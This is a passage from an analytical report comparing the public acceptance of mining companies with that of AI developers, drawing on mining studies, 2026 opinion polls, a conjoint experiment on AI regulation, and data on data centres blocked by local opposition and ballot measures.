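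Readers of the governance letter became more willing to accept the mine, even though they expected just as much dust, noise and damage from it. Tyler would predict this effect. The committee did not exist, so a promise was enough to produce the effect.

The governance letter also combined the company's own promises with a description of state law, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. An AI developer could easily copy the committee, but it could not truthfully claim to face mandatory conditions and heavy penalties in a country that has no such law for AI.

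The experiment also does not compare procedure and money fairly. The jobs letter was short, and McCrea and colleagues concede that a few hundred jobs may have been a weak inducement compared with a long list of commitments. The letter offered residents no share of the revenue, no payment and no new clinic. A modest forecast of jobs did little for acceptance, but the experiment did not test the effect of a large and certain benefit.

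The type of resource did not significantly affect how people responded to the letters, although they accepted coal seam gas less readily than the three kinds of mine. But each of the 16 conditions had only about 70 to 76 readers. The number is uncertain because the group sizes in the report add up to 1,121, a hundred short of the stated sample. An experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between coal and iron ore.

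### Two answers from the same people

McCrea and colleagues also ran a path analysis on the same participants. Perceived benefits had the largest total effect on acceptance, mainly because people who saw more benefits also thought them more fairly shared. Yet in the experiment, the jobs letter raised both perceived benefits and distributional fairness without measurably changing acceptance. The path analysis alone would therefore suggest that a company should promise jobs, while the experiment alone would suggest setting up a committee.

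The jobs letter may have raised acceptance by too little to detect. To illustrate with invented effect sizes, suppose the letter raised perceived benefits by 0.2 standard deviations and the total effect of perceived benefits on acceptance is 0.5. Acceptance should then rise by 0.1. About 610 people received the jobs information and about 610 did not, and with groups of that size a difference must reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant. The experiment would therefore miss a real effect of 0.1 more than half the time, so "no effect" in the table is a weaker finding than it sounds.

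The other explanation is that the path analysis overstates the relationships between the survey measures. It accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 71% of the variation in acceptance, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes, and a general liking for the company probably explains a good part of it. The trust items cover whether the company will do the right thing and act responsibly, while the relationship quality items cover whether it is open, honest and transparent. These are hardly separate opinions, and both sets of items came from the same survey question as those on procedural fairness. Somebody with a generally good impression of the company would agree with all of them.

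People's ratings also varied with firm views they already held. The roughly 46% who chose the statement that the environment is fragile and needs large changes in human behaviour to protect it rated the project less favourably on nearly every measure, whichever letter they had read. Such prior views could produce strong correlations between fairness, trust and acceptance in any of the surveys, even if none of the three caused another.

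The evidence that fair procedures increase acceptance of mining is stronger than the evidence that benefits do, because both surveys and experiments support it. The evidence for benefits relies much more on correlations, and the one direct test was weak.

Both kinds of study also rely on what people say. Respondents opposed the mine at Sanstwel by saying in a questionnaire that they would probably complain to acquaintances, discourage others from taking part or resist the project. They did not have to give up any time or join a protest. Even field experiments that give people information about real oil or mining revenue have to account for the gap between what people say and what they do.

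### Conditions in 47 real cases

In *How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?*, Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues (2021) examined 47 published case studies of real projects from 25 countries, mostly about mining. They checked each for ten conditions, including economic benefits, consultation, environmental damage, media coverage and protest. They then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it.

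Real cases are seldom all or nothing, so Dumbrell and colleagues scored every condition and outcome as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. To test whether consultation is necessary for keeping a licence, one takes the lower of the consultation and licence scores in each case, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the licence scores. A case with 0.67 for consultation and 1 for keeping the licence adds 0.67 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. The result is 1 if no company kept its licence more fully than it consulted. Dumbrell and colleagues required at least 0.9 to count a condition as necessary.

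No condition reached that threshold, either for keeping a licence or for losing one. Economic benefits (0.87) and consultation (0.85) came close for keeping one. Reducing the scores to yes or no gives a starker result.

| Condition | Licence kept | Licence threatened or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweighed costs | 11 | 21 |
| Benefits did not outweigh costs | 0 | 15 |
| Adequate consultation | 11 | 6 |
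| Inadequate consultation | 0 | 30 |
| Extensive media coverage | 0 | 31 |
| Limited media coverage | 11 | 5 |

All 11 companies that kept their licence had provided benefits and consulted people. Scored simply as yes or no, both conditions were necessary in this sample. The article's main finding that no condition is necessary depends on the finer scores falling just short of a chosen threshold. Neither condition was sufficient, since the licence was at risk in two-thirds of the projects whose benefits outweighed their costs and in 6 of the 17 that consulted adequately. According to the article's discussion, a lack of consultation is not sufficient to put a licence at risk, but this is hard to reconcile with its own table, where all 30 projects without adequate consultation had a licence at risk.

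A company could not use these figures to estimate its own chances. Researchers write about disputes more than about quiet mines, so 36 of the 47 licences were under threat or gone. One person assigned all the scores from published accounts, and a scholar explaining why a mine failed is likely to describe its consultation as poor. The standard for consultation was also low, since a company could meet it by sharing relevant information without acting on feedback. Media coverage is probably more a result of conflict than a cause, and keeping a project out of the news would not make it acceptable.

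The combinations are more informative. A company tended to keep its licence when it provided benefits, consulted people and received little media coverage, and either protests were few or property rights were poorly defined. The property rights result is odd, and Dumbrell and colleagues suspect that it reflects which disputes people label social licence issues. The main pattern broadly held when they left out media coverage and protest. It suggests that a company is mistaken to choose between providing benefits and giving people a fair hearing, because the successful companies had done both.

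Of the 36 projects whose social licence was threatened or lost, 24 went ahead with minor changes at most, although some of these may have changed course after the case studies ended. In the other 12, the company scaled back, delayed or stopped, or new rules barred the activity.

Only one company substantially changed its behaviour after paying sufficient compensation. Dumbrell and colleagues suggest that compensation can be an alternative to changing how a company operates, because people may tolerate pollution if the payment is good enough. That can be reasonable when the people who accept the money are the ones who live with the pollution. But an AI developer could pay a town, or even a whole country, and leave people elsewhere exposed to the same unsafe model.

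## Surveys and experiments on attitudes to AI companies

Pollsters have mostly asked people about AI itself, and worry about AI is different from distrust of the companies that build it. Someone may think AI is dangerous but its developers are honest, or use a chatbot every day and distrust its developer. Most people have never met anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas residents of a mining region can judge a company by years of living with its dust, working in its jobs and dealing with its staff.

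### Worry about AI and doubts about its developers

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports six years of answers to a question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes US adults feel. When the center, a non-partisan US research organisation, asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and these small changes mean little because the margin of sampling error is 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

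Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a more recent shift in opinion. In a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults on 19–23 March 2026, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the change may therefore have come from people forming an opinion. Pew's question would not capture some of this change, because it includes the option "equally concerned and excited" and does not measure how strongly people feel.

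*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), another Pew study, provides the best trend data on confidence in companies. It surveyed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The question covers companies that use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as those that develop it, so it does not measure trust in frontier developers alone.

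Although the overall share of people lacking confidence in the companies did not change, it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI also fell among Republicans, from 70% to 61%, and rose among Democrats, from 54% to 74%. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so some people were probably judging whoever was in power. If so, part of the distrust of AI companies reflects party loyalty, and a developer could do little to reduce it by publishing better safety reports.

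Meanwhile the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the wording of that question. Confidence in the companies did not improve despite this growth in use. In research published by King's College London, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues similarly found that even the heaviest users of AI were ambivalent, although technology companies often assume that the people most familiar with a product will like it most.

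People who are nervous about AI do not necessarily want companies out of it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 and published in June 2026. About 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 24% thought it was that risky for themselves. Still, 52% supported industry funding for AI research, slightly more than the 46.5% who supported federal funding. Some may simply not have wanted to pay for the research through their taxes.

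### AI companies beside oil and tobacco

A figure such as 59% is hard to interpret without knowing how people rate other industries. For comparison, the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by Verasight, a US polling firm, asked 1,690 adults on 18–19 June to weigh the good that eight types of company do against the harm.

| Type of company | More good (%) | About equal (%) | More harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
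| Banks and financial institutions | 38 | 42 | 20 |
| Pharmaceutical | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| **Artificial intelligence** | **27** | **37** | **37** |
| Oil and gas | 25 | 34 | 40 |
| Social media | 16 | 33 | 51 |
| Prediction markets | 10 | 37 | 53 |
| Casinos | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Tobacco | 7 | 19 | 75 |

Americans rate AI companies about as well as oil and gas companies, and much better than social media companies. This makes the comparison with extractive industries a little less far-fetched, at least in terms of reputation. Companies can also keep their customers despite a poor rating, as oil companies have.

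British opinion seems broadly similar. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, published in autumn 2026, found that most people in Britain take a negative view of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling companies much more. A separate YouGov (2026) poll of 2,051 British adults on 11–12 June, which did not cover AI firms, found that 57% were unfavourable to social media companies, 62% to utilities and 77% to tobacco. An industry can be unpopular without losing customers, as with water companies, whose customers have no other supplier.

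British opinion of AI companies has probably worsened. In January 2025, YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies that create* (2025) asked 5,697 adults for their view of companies that create AI models. If the published figures follow YouGov's usual order, 18% were favourable and 40% unfavourable, well short of the later unfavourable majority.

### Five complaints

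People make at least five complaints against AI companies, and low ratings do not show which of these they want put right. The complaints combine claims that the companies have taken what belongs to others with objections to unfair shares and unfair procedure.

| Complaint | Mainly a claim of | How well these polls measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trained models on people's work without consent | Taking | Not at all |
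| AI will cost jobs | Unfair shares, sometimes taking | Often, but as a forecast |
| Data centres raise electricity bills | Unfair shares, sometimes taking | Fairly well, among opponents of data centres |
| A few companies and owners get the wealth | Unfair shares | Indirectly, through support for remedies |
| Companies decide without the public | Unfair procedure | Two useful questions |

The complaint about training data is the clearest claim that AI developers have taken something from people, but none of the polls here covers it. In the nearest result, Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, which is a concern about privacy rather than training data. Measuring the complaint well would require surveying authors, illustrators and programmers directly, because a poll of the general public would include few authors.

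Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac's figure rose much faster, from 56% to 70% in less than a year, but only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. People can also expect job losses without blaming AI developers for them.

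A lost job counts as something taken in some cases but not in others. An illustrator may well feel robbed if her clients turn to a model trained on her drawings. A payroll clerk whose employer buys new software has a weaker claim to have owned the work, and is more likely to object that the company kept all the savings. A survey question about the number of jobs in the country cannot distinguish these two complaints, even though a licensing payment might satisfy the illustrator and would do nothing for the clerk.

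Electricity is a more immediate complaint. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. When interviewers read opponents three possible reasons, 72% said electricity costs were one of theirs, 64% said water use was, and 41% said noise was. So about 47% of all adults oppose a local data centre partly because of electricity costs. Most of them presumably object to an unfair burden, but some may also believe that cheap power belongs to the region and that the data centre has taken it.

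Quinnipiac's three reasons were all about the data centres themselves, so its poll did not test Bapna's suggestion that people also reject data centres because they distrust the AI inside them. Opponents who disliked both the noise and the industry could select only the noise as a reason.

The polls provide less evidence about concentrated wealth. Verasight asked what had made people's finances better or worse, and 25% thought AI companies had made theirs worse, while 12% thought AI companies had made theirs better. The other 63% saw no effect. By comparison, 58% thought President Trump's policies had made them worse off. So most Americans do not yet feel that AI companies have cost them money. Those who want a share of the companies' wealth are more likely to be thinking of future losses, or of fairness, than of money they have already lost.

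Quinnipiac asked whether "people or organizations that represent your interests" are leading the development of AI. Only 5% thought so, 47% thought not, and 46% did not know enough to say. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to think its leaders did not represent them (64%) than people who said they knew hardly anything (29%), so ignorance does not explain the distrust. The question does not distinguish between serving people's interests and consulting them, though a company could serve their interests without consulting them.

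Verasight came closer to measuring legitimacy, as distinct from trust, when it asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety. Of those surveyed, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure.

### Popular remedies and suspect motives

In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest systems. The same share wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before release, and 81% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

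Yet many people doubt the motives of companies that propose such rules. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have suggested for their own industry, 43% of respondents thought the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought they were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were not sure. A developer that sincerely wants mandatory testing may therefore get no credit for proposing it, even if people welcome the rule, and its support may make them suspicious of the rule.

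The Australian mining studies suggested that confidence in governance helps companies gain acceptance, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Many people evidently want the government to supervise AI companies but expect it to do it badly. A new AI law may therefore improve the companies' reputation less than strict mining law improved that of Nortor, the fictional company in the Australian experiment.

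Verasight also found majority support for a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the half of the sample told that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent who did propose it.

Support for the idea was five points lower when Sanders was named, but that gap may well be due to chance. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies that a difference between the two halves must reach about 5.3 points to be statistically significant. Naming Sanders may have made opinions stronger, since strong support was 24% instead of 21% and strong opposition was 15% instead of 12%, although differences that small could also be due to chance.

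Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about business, asked more broadly about sharing AI companies' wealth. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that nearly two-thirds think this wealth should bring everybody some direct financial gain. The share was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents preferred public ownership stakes, share transfers, and investment in retraining and AI safety. The write-up gives neither the sample size nor the question wording, so the figure deserves less weight than Verasight's.

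British support is lower, even for a milder measure. YouGov found that 47% of Britons would support a tax on AI and 20% would oppose it, which leaves about a third on neither side. The lower support could mean that Britons are more cautious than Americans about redistribution, or equally that they had a way to avoid answering.

### What happens when people may decline to answer

Verasight's question about the stock transfer used one sentence to describe a plan to hand over half of an industry's shares. Respondents had to choose from four answers, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, with no option to express uncertainty. Many of the same people chose that option when other questions offered it. A third were not sure about the companies' motives. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were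 not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

If a third of respondents would also have declined to answer the question about stock, and they came proportionally from both sides, support would be 46% instead of 69%, with about 21% opposed. The public fund would still have more supporters than opponents, but it would no longer have a majority. The requirement to publish safety tests would keep its majority under the same adjustment, with support falling from 89% to 59%, and more than half of respondents supported it strongly.

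Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,330 US citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March opposed new data centres in their area. Quinnipiac's survey, which overlapped with this period, found 65% opposed. Support was almost the same, at 21% in Annenberg's survey and 24% in Quinnipiac's. The difference in opposition is that 30% of Annenberg's respondents were neutral, while only about 11% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion.

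| Local data centres | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, by telephone | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, mostly online | 49 | 21 | 30 |

A neutral option probably explains much of the gap, though the surveys differed in other ways. Quinnipiac asked specifically about an *AI* data centre, and people may answer a live interviewer differently from a web form. The 16 points matter to a company planning a site because they may represent neighbours who lean against the project but have not committed themselves, and who could still be swayed either way by how fairly and competently the company hears their concerns.

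Small changes in the wording of a question about jobs may have a similar effect. Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, a more drastic outcome. Both figures are valid, but a campaigner could cite whichever suited the argument.

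Even within one survey, the form of a question can change the apparent result. In Verasight's poll, 60% disagreed that AI is having a positive impact on society overall, but only 37% thought AI companies do more harm than good. This gap more likely arose because the second question allowed a middle answer, which another 37% chose, than because people blame the technology and excuse the developers. To show whether the public distrusts AI more than AI companies, a survey would need to ask about both in the same form.

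People are also ambivalent about AI, which a single question can hide. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a pollster who asks only about harm, or only about benefits, will find a majority either way.

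Fortune (2026) cites a February poll by Verasight in which 56% of Americans were anxious about the rise of AI, and the June poll put the figure at 60%. If the two polls had similar margins of error, four points is about the smallest rise that would be statistically significant. Two polls four months apart are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when Pew's longer series has been flat for three years.

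### An experiment in seven countries

In a normal poll, people can support safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation without having to choose between them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which 14,239 people chose between invented proposals that differed in several features at once. They ran it in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 participants in each country.

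Each proposal for regulating AI had three features, and each feature had two possible values:

- **Objective:** strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- **Who writes the rules:** government authorities, or technology firms.
- **Level:** national, or international.

Lundgren and Tallberg showed each participant nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, for a total of 256,302 proposals. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both. A pair might include a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by technology firms. A single choice between them does not reveal which feature mattered to the participant. But the features of every proposal were assigned at random, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments,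 or to be international. Over many choices, those other features cancel out on average, and any remaining difference must come from safety itself.

People chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. These figures slightly understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so it could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%.

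The preference for government over company control was about a quarter as large, at around 3 points. By the same arithmetic, governments beat technology firms roughly 53 times in 100 when the two competed directly. In Verasight's poll, by contrast, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 15% thought the companies should. Americans did favour government in the experiment, so the gap is not only due to the other countries. People seem to care much less about who writes the rules than about their purpose when they have to weigh several features together.

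Even the 3-point preference for government is uncertain. Participants saw the three subjects in random order, and their preference for government was about 4 points stronger in the second block and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. Averaged over the three blocks, those increases account for about 2.3 points, which leaves a preference of less than 1 point in the first block. Participants may have developed a view as they thought about it, or they may have settled into a habit in their choices. The preference for safety did not depend on the order in this way.

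The countries differed most on who should write the rules.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
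| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to company control where the state is poorly equipped to regulate complex technology. That would fit Brazil and South Africa, and is a reason not to assume that outside oversight means government oversight in every country. Preferences also varied by how AI was used. People favoured government control for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace, where companies are already in charge.

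The study also helps to separate distrust of AI from distrust of the companies that develop it. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, after allowing for age, education and other attitudes. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation. This part of the study did not use random assignment, so these correlations may not be causal. If they are, demand for regulation comes more from fear of the technology than from dislike of the companies, and a widely trusted developer would still face calls for strict rules.

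About 39% of participants failed a deliberately hard attention check, but the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded them. A more important limit is that the proposals mentioned no trade-offs, such as a safety rule delaying a medicine or making a chatbot more expensive. The 12-point difference therefore measures a preference between two attractive phrases.

### The missing test of concessions

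The conjoint experiment compared ways of writing regulation and did not name an AI company. The Verasight survey named one but asked only whether people trusted it more than the government. None of these studies tests whether an audit, a published safety report or a dividend makes people trust a particular developer more, which a developer needs to know when choosing between concessions. Support for a measure is weak evidence that it would increase trust, since people may want OpenAI to publish its safety tests because they don't believe what it says about them.

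A researcher could adapt the Nortor experiment to test whether such measures change trust in a real developer and acceptance of it. All participants would read about the developer. They would be randomly assigned to read nothing more, or to read also that outside auditors could stop a release, that the company published its test results, or that every adult would receive a stated sum each year. Everyone would then answer the same questions about trust and acceptance. The researcher would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-percentage-point rise in the share who trust the company. It would be useful to test audits required by law separately from audits the company arranges itself, since the Australian letter mixed the two.

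Using a real company would make the test harder to pass. Nobody had heard of Nortor before reading its letter, so readers were not already suspicious of it. OpenAI and Anthropic would be making their promises to a public in which 43% already think the industry proposes rules for its own benefit. The dividend would need particular care, because a payment large enough to notice could make people more willing to tolerate a company without making them trust it.

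## What public refusal has cost mines and data centres

A blocked road costs a mining company money every day, unlike opposition expressed only in a survey. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate the cost of such conflict in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*. There is no equally thorough study of data centres, but several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and voters in ten US states gave a more direct measure of refusal in November 2026.

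### What conflict costs a mine

Franks and colleagues analysed 50 mining projects with prolonged or escalated conflict. They chose projects that had been written about or whose locations they knew from fieldwork. They also held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people at mining, oil and gas companies, and asked which costs of conflict were largest, most frequent and most often overlooked.

The most frequent cost was production lost through delay. Several interviewees said that mines costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build lost roughly $20 million for each week of delay. That figure is a net present value, which counts money expected in later years for less than money today. Franks and colleagues compared the figure with the public accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay in 2010 added $750 million to costs, or about $19 million a week. So $20 million a week is a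 reasonable figure for a very large mine, but it is not an average of the 50 cases. A company still exploring for minerals might lose $10,000 to $50,000 a day.

The largest losses came from projects that companies never built or expanded. The developers of the Esquel mine in Argentina wrote off $379 million in 2006 and gave up reserves they had valued at $1.33 billion. Interviewees thought companies most often overlooked the time senior managers spent on disputes. One company assumed that a site manager would spend 5% of the working week on them, but in one Asia-Pacific country the true figure was as high as 35–50%.

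In 15 of the 50 conflicts, the project was suspended or abandoned, disproportionately during planning or construction. Early conflict tends to make a company withdraw or redesign the project. Once the mine is running, the company is more likely to keep it and add social programmes, which compensate people for the damage without reducing it. Opponents also suffered heavily, with 21 of the 50 conflicts involving a death.

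There are three reasons for caution. Franks and colleagues picked serious conflicts, so their cases cannot show how often a mine runs into one. Some interviewees wanted cost figures to persuade their own bosses that community relations mattered, which gave them a motive to remember the expensive cases. And a company that knows the cost may simply budget for it, as one had already done by adding a 50% margin to its construction costs to cover delays from community conflict.

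### What investors make of local support

*Spinning Gold* (Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey, 2014) examined the same risk through share prices, using 26 gold mines owned by 19 listed companies between 1993 and 2008. Each company had at most three mines, so news about one could plausibly move its share price. Investors valued the gold at 72% less than the researchers calculated it would be worth if mined on schedule, given the gold price, the reserves and the cost of extraction.

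One explanation is that investors doubted whether the company would ever get to mine the gold. To test this, Henisz and colleagues coded more than 50,000 events from news reports, recording who did what to whom and scoring each event from −10 (extreme conflict) to +10 (close cooperation). They used the scores to estimate how likely each mine was to go ahead on time, then multiplied the value of its gold by that probability. This adjustment reduced the discount from 72% to between 37% and 13%.

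The 13–37% is what remains unexplained after allowing for the risk, not how much a company's discount would shrink if it won over its neighbours. The risk also included national politics. In a 2011 draft of the study, whose figures differ slightly, allowing for relations with local and other outside groups raised the 28 cents to 52. Allowing only for the political limits on the host government raised it to 46, and allowing for both raised it to between 63 and 86.

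Part of the improvement may be arithmetic. Multiplying the value of the gold by any fraction makes the market appear to value each remaining dollar more highly. Halving every mine's value would have turned the 28 cents into 56 without using any information about the neighbours. I find the study's checks on timing more convincing than the headline figure. The risk-adjusted value of the gold helped to predict the company's later market value, but market value did not predict later conflict.

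A gold mine is also an extreme case, because nearly all of its owner's value is in one place, and people can block the road to it.

### Counting blocked data centres

The tallies of blocked data centres differ mainly in what they count. Data Center Watch, an initiative of the firm 10a Labs, includes delays. Its count for 2025 is in Fortune (2026), its first-quarter count is in *Q1 2026* (2026), and its second-quarter count is in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The climate and energy publication Heatmap counts only cancellations, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports its figures. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, compiled a third list for Carbon Direct, a climate company since renamed Relae. Its latest figures are in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in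 Q3 doubled*, and McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*.

| Compiler | What it counts | Period | Projects | Announced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
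| Carbon Direct | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | January 2024–May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Relae | Stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Gutierrez gives the clearest definition, counting a project if it was designed for at least 100 megawatts or explicitly for AI, and if local opposition led directly to a refusal, a political reversal or a stall. Problems with the grid connection don't count. In 20 of the 46 cases, the developer withdrew before any formal vote. Another 14 had only stalled, for example because of a moratorium (a temporary halt to approvals) or a court order. Local bodies formally refused only seven. The published categories add up to 47 rather than 46, so the figures contain a small error.

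The dollar figures measure announced investment, not money lost. A company that withdraws a $1 billion plan has usually spent little of that sum, and it may come back. Google withdrew its proposal for a data centre in Indianapolis in September 2025, minutes before the council's decisive vote. A refusal would have barred it from reapplying for a year, whereas withdrawal allowed it to reapply after three months.

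Opposition is also hard to separate from other causes of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, accepts that some are delayed but disputes that half are.

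### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the largest wave of such votes on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). The side opposed to data centres won 40 of the 41. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, which leaves 13 in which they rejected something favourable to data centres. The 27 included five full bans and twelve partial ones. Several of the partial bans in Ohio apply to sites using more than 25 megawatts. That is a quarter of the size at which Gutierrez automatically counts a project as an AI data centre, so these bans restrict a frontier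 developer almost as much as a full ban would.

Bans of this kind are legally binding only inside the town, and courts can overturn them. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes one city where business groups sued over a referendum. The judge let the vote proceed but warned that a court could still invalidate the result. Other measures, including several in Illinois and one in New Jersey, were advisory, so councils may ignore them. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception among the 41 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial developments, including data centres, though they were not voting directly on a data centre.

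Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. In Ohio, the grassroots group Conserve Ohio backed changes to the charters of ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that some Ohio votes rejected an existing project while others were pre-emptive. Pre-emptive bans may not have cost developers anything yet.

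The places that voted are therefore a poor sample of the country. Residents who organise a petition usually expect their neighbours to agree, and a town content with its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Still, the size of the majorities is less unusual than the score of 40 to 1 suggests. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters sided against data centres. Among people who took a side in the two national polls on local data centres, 70–73% were opposed. If opposition everywhere were near that level, data centres would lose almost every local vote, even with more than a quarter of voters on their side.

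The votes and polls don't show how many people would accept a data centre on better terms. They also don't show that voters were rejecting AI, since a person can use a chatbot every day and still not want to live beside a data centre.

States could obstruct data centres much more than towns can. A developer can build just outside a village that opposes it, but most of the alternative sites with the same grid and tax regime are in the same state. Data Center Watch counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. Ruddock reports that the governors elected in Georgia and Maine in November have both called for a pause.

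### What a month's delay might cost

A rough calculation shows how a data centre compares with a mine. It uses Fortune's figure of $16 billion for the cost of a data centre in Saline, Michigan. The other assumptions are invented. The land, building and grid connection cost $6 billion, and the computers cost $10 billion. The owner could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, has spent $500 million by the time it is waiting for permits, and expects the computers to be worthless after five years, whether or not they have been used.

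Each month of delay costs the owner a twelfth of 10%, or about 0.8%, of what it has spent so far. If the computers are already in the building, each month of delay also wastes one of their 60 months of useful life.

| When the delay happens | Spent so far | Return forgone | Computer life wasted | Cost of one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permits | $0.5 billion | $4 million | None | $4 million |
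| Building finished, no computers | $6 billion | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| Computers installed but idle | $16 billion | $133 million | $167 million | $300 million |

Delaying the large mine costs $20 million a week, or about $87 million a month, so delaying a data centre could cost either much less or much more. The table leaves out idle contractors, penalties owed to customers and any profit above 10%. It also leaves out the damage of falling behind a rival, which may be what a frontier developer fears most. However, an owner could avoid much of the $300 million by moving the computers to another site.

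Most local opposition comes while the company is still waiting for permits, when a month's delay costs it very little. A town's power at that stage comes from being able to refuse the project altogether. A court order stopping a finished data centre would cost the company far more, but by then the company also has far more reason to fight.

### Why unpopular companies can keep growing

So far, public disapproval has done little visible harm to the business of AI. Americans' confidence in AI companies has stayed low, but their use of chatbots has grown, and so has developers' revenue. Customers who spend heavily on AI are unlikely to leave because a town in Ohio has banned data centres. SemiAnalysis, for example, mentions spending more than $170,000 in one week on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

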